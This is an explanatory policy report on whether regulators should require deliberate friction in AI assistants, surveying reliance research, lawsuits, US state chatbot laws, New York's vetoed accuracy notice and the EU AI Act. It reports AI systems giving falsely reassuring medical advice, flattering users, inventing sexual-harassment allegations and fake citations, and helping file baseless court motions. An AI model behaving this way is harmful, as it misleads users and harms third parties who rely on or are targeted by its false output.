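# Should regulators require deliberate friction in AI assistants, and what would compliance look like?

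## What deliberate friction is and what it is meant to fix

Deliberate friction is a feature designed to slow, interrupt or complicate the use of a product so that the user thinks or checks before going on. In AI assistants, meaning general-purpose conversational products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, it can range from a line of small print to an answer that stays locked until the user does something. Before chatbots, designers of social media and anti-distraction tools had tried time limits, lockouts and prompts to reflect before sharing, according to *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026). Some US states now require periodic reminders in companion chatbots, which people use to sustain a personal relationship. Whether regulators should also require friction in general-purpose assistants depends a good deal on what the friction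 is supposed to prevent.

Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, asked ChatGPT about recurrent dizzy spells in 2025. According to his lawsuit, described in *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (Reuters, 2026), the answers recommended staying at home and limiting movement. He says he later asked about tenderness in his groin, was told it was probably nothing dangerous, and was in hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors thought his lack of movement had probably brought on. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded that the product is not a doctor and should never substitute for medical care.

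### Five kinds of friction

Five features recur in the debate, and Winters would have encountered each at a different point. A standing notice is a fixed message, such as "AI can make mistakes". It would have stayed near the text box throughout, the same for a question about groin pain as for one about a recipe. A break reminder suggests stopping after a set period of use. Winters used ChatGPT for months and might have seen dozens, but none would have addressed the answer about groin pain. An uncertainty display signals how likely a particular answer is to be right, so "probably nothing dangerous" might have carried a low-confidence mark. A verification step makes the user do something before using the answer, such as opening a health service's page on blood clots. A counter-argument gives the case against the answer, which here is that tenderness in the groin of someone who has hardly moved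 for weeks can mean a clot.

Software around the model produces standing notices, break reminders and verification steps, whatever the model writes. Adding counter-arguments normally means changing the model's words, which a firm does through training or through the background instructions it gives the model. Uncertainty displays can work either way, as a coloured mark beside the text or as a phrase like "I am not sure about this" within it. Advice written by the model can disappear over a long conversation, as Winters alleges happened with ChatGPT's advice to see a professional. A notice built into the interface cannot disappear in this way, but it also cannot respond to what the user has just asked.

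Only some of the designs that slow people down count as deliberate friction. Chen and Gero collected 73 designs from 24 research papers and found that most either demand a contribution from the user, restrict access to the output, or reshape the output. They then built six versions of a chatbot based on these approaches and had 24 people use them for short writing tasks. All six made the work longer and more laborious than an ordinary chatbot did, but they also left people feeling that the text was more their own. The effects on memory were less consistent. Chen and Gero rejected designs that shook the text or scrambled its capitals, because users' effort went into dealing with the interface instead of the task. *It Matters How You Say It*, a 2026 paper, argues that users should understand why the assistant is asking them to pause, since badly aimed friction produces frustration instead of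 reflection. The legal scholar Brett Frischmann, interviewed for Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, compares good friction to speed bumps, which towns put on some residential streets but nobody wants every five yards.

### Overreliance, underreliance and appropriate reliance

Researchers describe the problem in terms of reliance, which refers to a user's behavior rather than their attitude. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) distinguishes reliance from trust because someone may doubt an assistant but still use its output when short of time. Each case can then be classified by whether the answer was right and whether the user accepted it.

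| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Appropriate reliance | Overreliance |
| **The user rejects it** | Underreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Winters's case, as alleged, is one of overreliance, but friction can also push people into underreliance. In an invented example, an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and a warning makes people reject one answer in five regardless of quality. They avoid 2 of the 10 wrong answers but lose 18 of the 90 right ones. The warning does more good than harm only if acting on a wrong answer is more than nine times as harmful as losing a right one. That may be true for a question about a possible blood clot, but it is not true for a spelling question. If the assistant gets 99 answers in 100 right, acting on a wrong answer has to be more than 99 times as harmful.

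Useful friction helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them warier. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, includes that ability in its definition of appropriate reliance. By that definition, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is only complying, even though they will do well. Most remedies either get users to weigh the evidence for themselves or show how certain the model is, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Verification steps and counter-arguments do the first, and uncertainty displays do the second. Standing notices and break reminders do neither. They are the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so by themselves they do not help users tell the two apart.

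### Three harms, which need different features

The harm in the Winters case came from acting on an AI's errors, which is also the harm that most of the experiments address. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that cases involving overreliance had grown in number as AI spread and had remained a sustained share of the total. This is roughly what we would expect if people were using AI more and checking it about as badly as before. Because this harm happens one answer at a time, friction against it has to arrive with the answer and give the user information about it.

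Deskilling, the loss of skill through disuse, is a separate problem from errors because it can happen even when every answer is right. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a study in which endoscopists performed colonoscopies less well after continued exposure to AI assistance. In another study, of 52 novice programmers, those who had AI help understood the concepts and debugging less well and were not much more efficient. An uncertainty display does not prevent deskilling, however accurate it is, because the remedy is for people to keep doing part of the work. Features that ask for the user's own attempt before showing an answer, or that reply with questions, could help them do that. The evidence for deskilling is also more limited than the evidence for errors. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that most of the studies are one-off surveys of self-reported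 data, which makes it hard to separate the effect of AI from other differences between heavy users and everyone else.

Emotional dependence and overuse have even less to do with accuracy. In a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users that Chalkidis and Søgaard also cite, people who spent more time with the assistant tended to be lonelier and to socialise less, though this association does not show which came first. Break reminders are meant to reduce this harm, but they may give users information they already have. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Orlando, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on the companion site Character.AI, which displayed a notice that everything its characters say is made up. Subramanian (2026), in *A UX Design Perspective on Improving AI Safety*, cites the case and doubts that an hourly reminder can do much about emotional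 overreliance; a child who talks about self-harm needs a route to a crisis service or a trusted adult. Chalkidis and Søgaard expect people with a real dependence to ignore suggestions to stop, and favour enforced time limits. These would be easy to build, since free plans already cut people off for hours once they have used up their allowance, though currently for financial reasons.

A feature that reduces one harm can worsen another. A chatbot that answers with questions may help a student keep their skills, but it also prolongs the conversation, which is bad for someone who already uses it too much. If legislators require "friction" without naming the harm, firms can choose which feature to add, and the cheapest is usually a notice.

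### The argument for intervening

Supporters of a mandate argue that the market will not supply enough friction. Firms compete on ease of use, and any firm that adds steps risks losing customers to rivals that don't. Chalkidis and Søgaard see no clear commercial incentive to build assistants that make users think, and a clear disincentive to add features that send users away, since these reduce traffic.

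Competition might still reward careful products if people could tell when an assistant had misled them, but *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they mostly cannot. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that always argued for the right answer or one that always argued for a wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that a record of being helpful made no difference. The questions were hard (an earlier group scored 47% with two options to choose from), so participants had little knowledge of their own to rely on, but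 the same is true of most people who ask about a symptom or a contract.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people who can consult AI also stop noticing the limits of what they know. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. The experimenters chose a weak model and questions that would defeat it, so the advice was nearly always wrong. In a later experiment that recorded confidence, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. These figures do not measure how often assistants mislead people in ordinary use, but they do show that people's own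 confidence gives them little warning when it happens.

The last part of the argument is that some of the harm falls on other people. The insurer Nippon Life (2026) is suing OpenAI over the conduct of Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her that nobody could reopen the case. According to Nippon's complaint, she put his letter into ChatGPT, asked whether he was gaslighting her, got the answer that he was, and dismissed her lawyers. With ChatGPT's help, she then filed 21 motions in the closed case and 44 motions and other requests in a second one. The filings included a citation to a case that Nippon says does not exist. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* puts the cost of responding at $300,000. A notice addressed to Dela Torre would not have accounted for that cost, because she did not bear it. Two studies that Kalish (2026)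 cites in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* flagged AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. That figure does not measure quality, and some of those filings are surely better than what the people who filed them could have written alone.

### The argument for leaving it to firms and users

According to Law360's summary of *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI argues that individuals who misuse the chatbot are responsible. Opponents of mandates argue more broadly that adults can judge for themselves and that firms already help them do so. The claim about firms has some support. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering, and even by Winters's account the answers at first included advice to see a doctor. Models also improve without added friction. A man spent three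 weeks in hospital after consulting ChatGPT and replacing table salt with sodium bromide. When Illingworth put the question to four chatbots in October 2026, for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, none repeated the mistake. Illingworth's remaining complaint was about what the answers left out, which a confidence mark on the sentences they included would not catch either.

Opponents' best evidence that adults can judge for themselves comes from professionals. Most of the software engineers surveyed in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026) refuse to deploy AI-written code without review, although many now consult an assistant before the documentation or a colleague. Stakes also affect how people use AI. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong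 one, people asked for AI advice less often and their accuracy with it rose from 10% to 17%, still well short of the 33% that people without AI achieved under the same stakes. Friction can also harm people by causing them to rely on AI too little. OpenAI says 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and its spokesman worries about "getting in the way" of them.

The two sides are partly describing different users. Engineers run their code and see it fail, and that kind of feedback helped participants in Jones and colleagues' study learn whom to believe. A patient or a litigant may not discover an error until weeks later, if ever. The case for a mandate therefore looks strongest for medical, legal and similar questions, where errors surface late and some of the harm falls on other people. It looks much weaker for AI assistants in general.

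### Design standards and performance standards

A regulator who decides to act can set a design standard or a performance standard. A design standard prescribes a feature's wording, position or timing. Washington's law on companion chatbots is an example. From January 2027, it will require a disclosure at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. An inspector can check this by looking at the screen, but a firm complies in full even if nobody reads the message. A performance standard prescribes a result and leaves the means to the firm. It might require, to use invented figures, that users in a set test accept no more than 20% of wrong answers and at least 90% of right ones. Both limits are needed because a firm could meet the first alone by making users distrust every answer. Such a rule allows for better designs than the legislator has thought of, but it requires an agreed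 test. The court order that Winters wants has elements of both standards. It would have ChatGPT end the conversation whenever a user needs immediate medical help, which specifies the feature precisely but makes compliance depend on how often the software recognises an emergency.

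## What current laws and proposals require

Almost every legal requirement for friction in chatbots is a design standard, and most prescribe a notice. By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve require firms to tell users, at least in some circumstances, that they are talking to software. Neither these laws nor the European Union's AI Act requires an assistant to show ordinary users how uncertain an answer is, argue against the answer, or withhold it until they have checked something. In 2026, New York's legislature passed a more modest bill that would have required every generative AI system to display a statement that its output may be wrong, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it.

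### New York's accuracy notice

The bill grew out of false claims of sexual harassment that Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger, made about state legislators. In April 2024 a reader sent the politics magazine City & State a screenshot of one such claim. Reporters then entered the names of more than a dozen legislators with the words "sexual harassment", and for most of them the chatbot made up allegations, investigations and punishments (City & State, *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment*, 2024). In one answer it also made up a state senator. Those falsely accused included Kristen Gonzalez and Clyde Vanel, who chaired the Senate and Assembly panels responsible for AI bills. When reporters asked directly whether someone had been accused, the chatbot often answered correctly that it could find nothing.

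The state's attorney general, Letitia James, wrote to Meta the next day. City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024) reports that her office had run its own tests and received citations to fake articles from The New York Times and CBS News. Meta apologised, and its spokesman said the company already told users that responses might be "inaccurate or inappropriate". By Meta's account, the product that prompted the bill already carried roughly the notice that the bill would require. A more prominent notice might have helped the legislators if other people had read it and doubted the stories, but a citation to a national newspaper would have made the stories more believable.

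Vanel and Gonzalez introduced a New York bill on generative AI notices in the 2023–24 session and again in January 2025. New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025) shows that the 2025 version first required a "warning" to consistently remind users that outputs may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". Legislators later changed "warning" to "notice" and removed both "inappropriate" and the language about consistent reminders. The final text, New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), would have required the owner, licensee or operator of a generative AI system to "clearly and conspicuously display a notice" on its user interface that outputs "may be inaccurate". This is only a standing notice, in the terms used earlier, and firms would have had 90 days to comply after the bill became law.

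The final text imposed a lighter duty than the New York State Assembly's original text but a much higher maximum penalty. The original set the maximum at the lesser of $25 per user and $100,000 for each calendar year. The final text allowed up to $1,000 for each user who did not get the notice, with no overall limit. For a hypothetical service with a million users in New York, the maximum penalty would have risen from $100,000 a year to $1 billion. A court would be unlikely to impose a penalty near that size, but the figure helps explain why firms fought a requirement that many of them already met.

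The Assembly passed the bill on January 28, 2026 and the Senate on March 9, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411*. Trade groups then appealed to the governor. In a letter dated August 25, the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that people stop noticing warnings they see all the time, as they have with cookie banners (CCIA, 2026). The American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026) had made the same point two weeks earlier, adding that customers who did notice the warnings might distrust accurate information about their payments or benefits. A warning could have both effects, though not on the same user.

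Some of the opposition concerned language that legislators had already removed from the bill. CCIA objected to the requirement to remind users consistently, and The Business Council, which represents employers in the state, objected to the word "inappropriate" in *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*. The objection to the bill's scope was better founded, because the bill's definition of generative AI covered images, video and audio as well as text, and it made no exception for software used only by a firm's own staff. The Business Council asked what accuracy would mean for a generated picture. Campbell (2026) reports in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied on the bill.

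Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, 2026. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but that the bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and applied regardless of context. It would have covered artistic and expressive work that nobody intends as fact, which she thought raised practical problems and possibly constitutional ones under free-speech law. Her objections concern which products should carry the notice, and they leave open whether a chatbot that answers medical questions should carry one. Vanel told Campbell that he hoped to agree on a new version with Hochul's office in 2027.

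A compromise is easy to imagine. Hochul acted on 61 bills in the same batch and signed at least five of them in exchange for promised amendments (Clark, 2026, *Full list*). The American Fintech Council's letter outlines a narrower bill, limited to general-purpose AI, with workable rules for voice products and exemptions for internal and ordinary customer-service tools. That bill would meet most of Hochul's stated objections, but not all, because people also use general-purpose assistants to write fiction.

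The veto changed little for most users. ChatGPT already displays a notice of this kind, while Grok, the assistant on the social network X, has one in its terms of service but not on the screen where people type, as Campbell notes. The bill would have required products like Grok to show the notice on that screen and stopped the others from removing theirs later. It would have led people to check more answers only if such notices work.

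### State laws on companion chatbots

The accuracy notice failed, but rules for companion chatbots spread quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in a single year. By September 1, twelve states had companion chatbot laws, and those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026).

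New York's law came first, in November 2025. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), an operator (the firm that offers the chatbot to the public) must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if the interaction continues, but it need not give the opening notice more than once a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires less for adults, who get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must give a reminder every three hours and suggest a break. Washington's HB 2225 will require reminders every three hours for adults and every hour for minors, and operators will have to prevent the chatbot from contradicting the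 reminders, according to the Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *AI Chatbot Companions*.

Most of the table comes from a survey by two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*. Some of the intervals come from MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). "If misleading" means the duty applies only when a reasonable person would think they were talking to a human. "Or permanent" means a notice that stays on the screen can replace the timed one.

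| State | AI disclosure to all users | Repeat reminder for adults | Repeat reminder for minors | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | If misleading | None | Every 3 hours, with a break suggestion | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado | Always | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours, or permanent | January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut | If misleading | Every 3 hours | Hourly, or permanent | January 1, 2027 |
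| Georgia | Always | Every 3 hours | Hourly | July 1, 2027 |
| Hawaii | If misleading | None | Hourly, with a break suggestion, or permanent | In force by September 2026 |
| Idaho | If misleading | None | Every 3 hours, or permanent | July 1, 2027 |
| Iowa | If misleading | None | Every 3 hours, or permanent | July 1, 2027 |
| Nebraska | If misleading | None | Every 3 hours, or permanent | July 1, 2027 |
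| New York (Article 47) | Always | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | November 5, 2025 |
| Oregon | If misleading | None | Every 3 hours, with a break suggestion | January 1, 2027 |
| Rhode Island | Always | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington (HB 2225) | Always | Every 3 hours | Hourly | January 1, 2027 |

Lawyers who track these statutes disagree about three entries. MultiState, which monitors state legislation, lists Iowa's three-hour reminder as applying to all users and lists no hourly rule for minors in Georgia. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, dates Connecticut's law to October 1, 2026, while Eichen and Leong, as well as Tobey and colleagues, place it in 2027. A firm operating in those states would need to check these points in the statutes.

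Despite their name, some of these laws also cover general-purpose assistants. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska regulate any publicly available service that mainly simulates human conversation. California, Connecticut and Washington regulate chatbots that can sustain a relationship across several interactions, and Eichen and Leong expect this definition to cover many general-purpose products, whatever their makers intended. The other five states' laws apply only to chatbots designed to simulate a relationship, and may not cover a product that never asks personal questions unprompted. So an assistant like ChatGPT will probably be regulated in seven of the twelve states once all the laws are in force.

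Those duties amount to two of the five kinds of friction. The AI disclosure is a standing notice, but it covers only what the user is talking to, not whether the answers are reliable. Someone can know that ChatGPT is software and still trust its answer about a pain in the groin. Only California, Hawaii and Oregon require break reminders, and only for minors. Six states let operators show minors a permanent notice instead of the timed one, which removes the interruption. Timed reminders also appear only in long sessions, so a person who asks one medical question and leaves after five minutes will see an opening notice at most, however much they later rely on the answer.

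Eichen and Leong's survey lists no duty to display uncertainty, present a counter-argument or make the user verify anything. The closest requirement in the twelve laws is a crisis protocol. Every state requires operators to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and refer them to a service such as the 988 crisis line. This protocol fits none of the five kinds of friction, but unlike a notice, it responds to what the user has written. Five states require evidence-based detection methods, which Eichen and Leong take to rule out simple keyword filters. These laws already require firms to recognise one kind of high-stakes conversation and step in, and a rule for medical or legal questions could work similarly. It would be harder to apply because people ask about symptoms far more often than they express suicidal intent, and most questions about symptoms need no interruption.

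A Utah law outside the group of twelve does take account of the stakes. Firms normally have to disclose that a chatbot is AI only when a consumer clearly asks. According to Wiley Rein, they must disclose it prominently and without being asked in higher-risk dealings connected with regulated occupations, such as those involving health, legal or financial services. Even then, they only have to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

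Penalties vary more than duties. Colorado can fine an operator $5,000 per violation and counts each output as a separate violation, while Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cap civil penalties at $500,000 per operator. Individuals can sue in California, Oregon and Washington. In the other nine states, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### Newer rules for minors

On September 10, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, which repeals SB 243's specific protections for minors, including the three-hour break reminder. From July 2027, operators that admit children will have to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits, according to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*. They will also have to turn off the chatbot's long-term memory by default. Lecher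 (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the bills Newsom signed include limits on chatbot sessions. A session limit enforces the break that a reminder only suggests, and Chalkidis and Søgaard preferred limits for people with a real dependence.

The risk assessments and audits bring California a little closer to a performance standard. Firms must assess specified harms, including severe psychological harm and intrusions on privacy, and report what they have done to reduce them, but Eichen and Leong mention no level of safety that the chatbot has to reach. The law may also affect adults, because operators must either determine each user's age or apply the children's protections to everyone. A firm that does not want to check ages could end up giving adults the same restricted version as a 12-year-old. This could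 include adults using some general-purpose products, which Eichen and Leong think the definition of a companion chatbot will cover.

New York went further by restricting what chatbots may say to minors. On October 28, 2026, less than a month before vetoing the accuracy notice, Hochul signed S9051B, which prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots for users under 18. They include flattery, encouragement of secrecy, and suggestions that the chatbot is a real person with emotions or opinions, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If a firm breaks it, the attorney general can seek damages, the destruction of data or the closure of the chatbot. A policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press, which wrote the story, that several categories are broad or undefined,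 a problem that matters more when the law is enforced.

S9051B removes features rather than adding them, so it requires none of the five kinds of friction. It could still reduce overreliance, since a chatbot that flatters a teenager is unlikely to tell them they are mistaken. But one of its prohibitions might also discourage a useful kind of friction. Before Hochul signed the bill, Eichen and Leong noted that it covered chatbots that frame outputs as their own opinions. A cautious firm might therefore avoid phrases such as "I think" or "I am not sure", which are among the simplest ways for an assistant to express uncertainty. A state that wanted uncertainty displays for minors would need to clarify that the ban does not cover those displays.

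LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law also requires firms to check ages by several methods, at least one of which must not rely on government identification. Age checks are friction in the ordinary sense, and many adults will find them more annoying than a notice. But they do not help anyone judge an answer, so they are not deliberate friction in the sense used here.

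### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers notices and overreliance in separate articles. If an AI system interacts directly with people, Article 50 requires its provider to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI by the time of the first interaction, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The article has applied since August 2, 2026, and sets no interval for repeating the notice. For an ordinary user of an assistant, the Act therefore requires at most a standing notice that the assistant is an AI, much like the US state laws. Often it requires no notice, because few people who open ChatGPT think they are talking to a human.

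Article 14 addresses overreliance much more directly. It requires providers of high-risk systems, which include software for screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. Providers can meet this duty with training material, an uncertainty display or something else, so the article resembles a performance standard, but it does not specify a test. It is meant for staff who supervise a system, such as a recruiter reading a ranked list of candidates, and does not cover a member of the public who asks an assistant about a contract.

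One paragraph of Article 14 applies when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. Nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. European legislators were evidently willing to slow a decision down when a false match could lead to an arrest and trained staff could check it. An assistant's users have neither the training nor a colleague to ask, so a rule for them would have to specify a check that one untrained person can carry out.

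The original Act also set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, including these. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

China's draft rules for human-like AI services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025, would have required providers to tell users clearly that they were interacting with AI. After two hours of continuous use, providers would have had to suggest a break through a pop-up or similar message. That interval is an hour shorter than the usual one in US states, and the draft applied it to adults as well as minors. Providers would also have had to remind users that the content came from AI when they detected signs of excessive dependence. This improves on a simple timer because it depends on how the person uses the service,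 but it requires providers to monitor users closely enough to detect those signs.

### Proposals that go further

The federal bill H.R. 7757 would extend the state approach nationwide without adding much to it. Chatbot providers would have to disclose that their product is AI at the start of a user's first conversation and again when asked, according to IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human*. They would also have to give crisis information to users who mention suicide, prevent chatbots from falsely claiming a professional licence, and adopt policies that encourage breaks in certain situations. The chatbot provisions in the KIDS Act package, which a House committee has approved, call for breaks after three hours of uninterrupted use, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reports. Of the five kinds of friction, these measures again include only a standing notice and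 a break reminder, and a one-time notice would be weaker than New York's daily one. The licence rule is more relevant to overreliance, because people may give more weight to medical advice from a chatbot that calls itself a doctor, but an assistant can be wrong about a blood clot without claiming any credentials.

*The Right to Friction* (Valente, 2026), a proposal on the European Commission's online discussion platform Futurium, would go beyond requiring notices. Its seven suggestions for the AI Act were drafted with the help of AI and are one contributor's ideas, not Commission policy. The central suggestion, "friction on demand", would apply to systems that undergo the Act's conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the rules before it goes on sale. These systems would have to show that they can challenge users more strongly when users want it, by offering counter-arguments or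 withholding approval. Firms would have to tell users about this option when they sign up and at intervals afterwards. This would make counter-arguments a legal requirement, which none of the US laws does, and the repeated notice would have some practical use.

Valente also wants firms to measure the harm from too little friction, which he calls the deliberation deficit:

Δ(t) = ∫₀ᵗ max(0, F_th − F(s)) · A(s) ds

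Here F_th is the least friction a person needs in order to think independently, F(s) is the friction the system supplies at time s, and A(s) is the user's autonomy. At each moment the formula multiplies any shortfall in friction by autonomy and adds the result to a running total. The idea that small shortfalls accumulate is plausible and fits what researchers suspect about deskilling. But Valente gives no unit for friction or autonomy, so a regulator cannot check the total. The weighting also seems to conflict with his claim that the deficit builds up fastest in people with the least capacity to deliberate, because for the same shortfall the formula gives a lower total to a user with less autonomy.

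The legal basis for Valente's proposals also has gaps. He cites Article 52 for the duty to inform users, but that was its number in an earlier draft of the Act, and the final version puts it in Article 50. More importantly, several of his proposals rest on articles that apply to high-risk systems. He would add companion and therapeutic chatbots to that category, but general-purpose assistants would mostly remain outside it, so those proposals would not cover most people who ask about symptoms or contracts.

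Even if the law did cover those assistants, friction on demand would mainly help people who already have doubts, and they can already ask most assistants to argue the other side. Valente also proposes that systems detect when a user wants to be challenged, but Winters, by his own account, wanted reassurance about his groin and gave no sign of wanting to be challenged. To help someone like him, a rule would have to require the assistant to offer the counter-argument unasked, at least when the question is medical and a wrong answer could do serious harm.

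## Warning notices and break reminders

A notice is the easiest form of friction to require, but it protects users only if they notice the message, understand it, believe it applies to the answer in front of them, remember it when they make a choice, and act on it. In a hypothetical case where four in five of the users who reach each step complete it, only about a third complete all five.

For the warning near the text box to help Scott Winters, the pastor with the blood clot, he would have had to notice it, realise that "mistakes" could include medical ones, doubt the answer about his groin, still doubt it when deciding whether to see a doctor, and then go. Experiments rarely measure all of these steps. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the research and separated doubting an answer from checking it and from relying on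 it. People can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. Nearly every study measured reliance but few measured doubt, so when a notice fails, the data seldom show which step failed.

Repetition weakens at least two of the steps. People stop noticing a message they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. They also have less reason to believe it. Suppose an assistant is right 95 times in 100 and shows the same warning every time. A user who checks every answer will find nothing wrong with 95 of them. Ignoring the warning is then fairly sensible, but it leaves the user exposed to the five wrong answers.

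### What cigarette warnings achieved

Tobacco researchers have tested warnings more thoroughly than almost anyone else. A meta-analysis by Noar, Hall and colleagues (2015), *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, covers 37 studies, with 33,613 participants, that compared picture warnings with text-only ones. But few experiments have tracked what smokers did afterwards.

Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, tested warning labels on cigarette packs for four weeks with 2,149 smokers in California and North Carolina. Participants brought in their cigarettes every week and staff labelled the packs. One group got a text warning on the side, and the other got a picture and text across the top half of the front and back. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit for at least a day, compared with 34% in the text group. At the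 end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group said they had not smoked for a week.

The pictures increased fear, thoughts about the harms and conversations about quitting, but they did not change how likely smokers thought they were to come to harm. UNC's *Picture warnings on cigarette packs change behavior* describes a follow-up analysis, which concluded that the pictures worked because they were upsetting and memorable. They seem to have helped people notice and remember a danger they already believed in. Both groups had a warning, so the trial shows what pictures add to text, not what text achieves alone. A chatbot's notice resembles the small text on the side of the pack, which was less effective than the pictures.

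A later trial, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021), was less encouraging. It recruited 357 daily smokers in San Diego who were not ready to quit. For three months, one group could buy cigarettes in ordinary US packs, another in blank packs, and a third in packs with a graphic Australian image such as a gangrenous foot. People with the graphic packs thought about quitting more often but smoked about as much as the others, which saliva tests confirmed. Only 5.5% of them had quit for 30 days, compared with 4.7% of those with ordinary packs. So few people quit that the trial cannot rule out a benefit as large as the one Brewer and colleagues found, but it suggests that a warning works better on people who are already inclined to follow it. *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*, a trial with Marlboro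 smokers, also found that graphic warnings made no difference to consumption.

Over 70% of the studies in the systematic review *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products* were not randomised, so taxes or advertising bans might explain some of the changes they recorded. One of those studies followed thousands of smokers in four countries and found that graphic and text warnings both lost some of their effect over time, though Canada's kept more of it than Britain's.

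Even the favourable tobacco results do not transfer easily to AI assistants. The advice on a cigarette pack is to stop smoking, which is right for every cigarette, whereas the advice in an assistant's notice is to check the answer, which is wasted effort for most answers and requires people to know where to look. A frightening picture beside every answer might well stop people from believing the wrong ones, but it would also cause underreliance on the correct ones. Smokers do not face this problem, because they lose nothing of medical value by overreacting to a warning.

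### What browser warnings show about habituation

Warnings in web browsers are a closer comparison, because people meet them while trying to do something else and many turn out to be false alarms. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better, though a new colour or layout gives the reader no new reason to believe the message.

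Some warnings are useful despite habituation. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to real users of Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing sites. When the browser could not confirm that a connection was secure, Firefox users clicked through 33% of the warnings and Chrome users 70%. Design probably accounts for part of that gap, but the two browsers also had different users, and Firefox could save an exception so that the same warning did not reappear.

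Felt and colleagues then redesigned Chrome's warning for *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015). The new version made the safe choice a prominent button and put the option to proceed behind a less obvious link. Making the safe choice easier raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points, even though the redesign failed in its other aim of helping people understand the threat.

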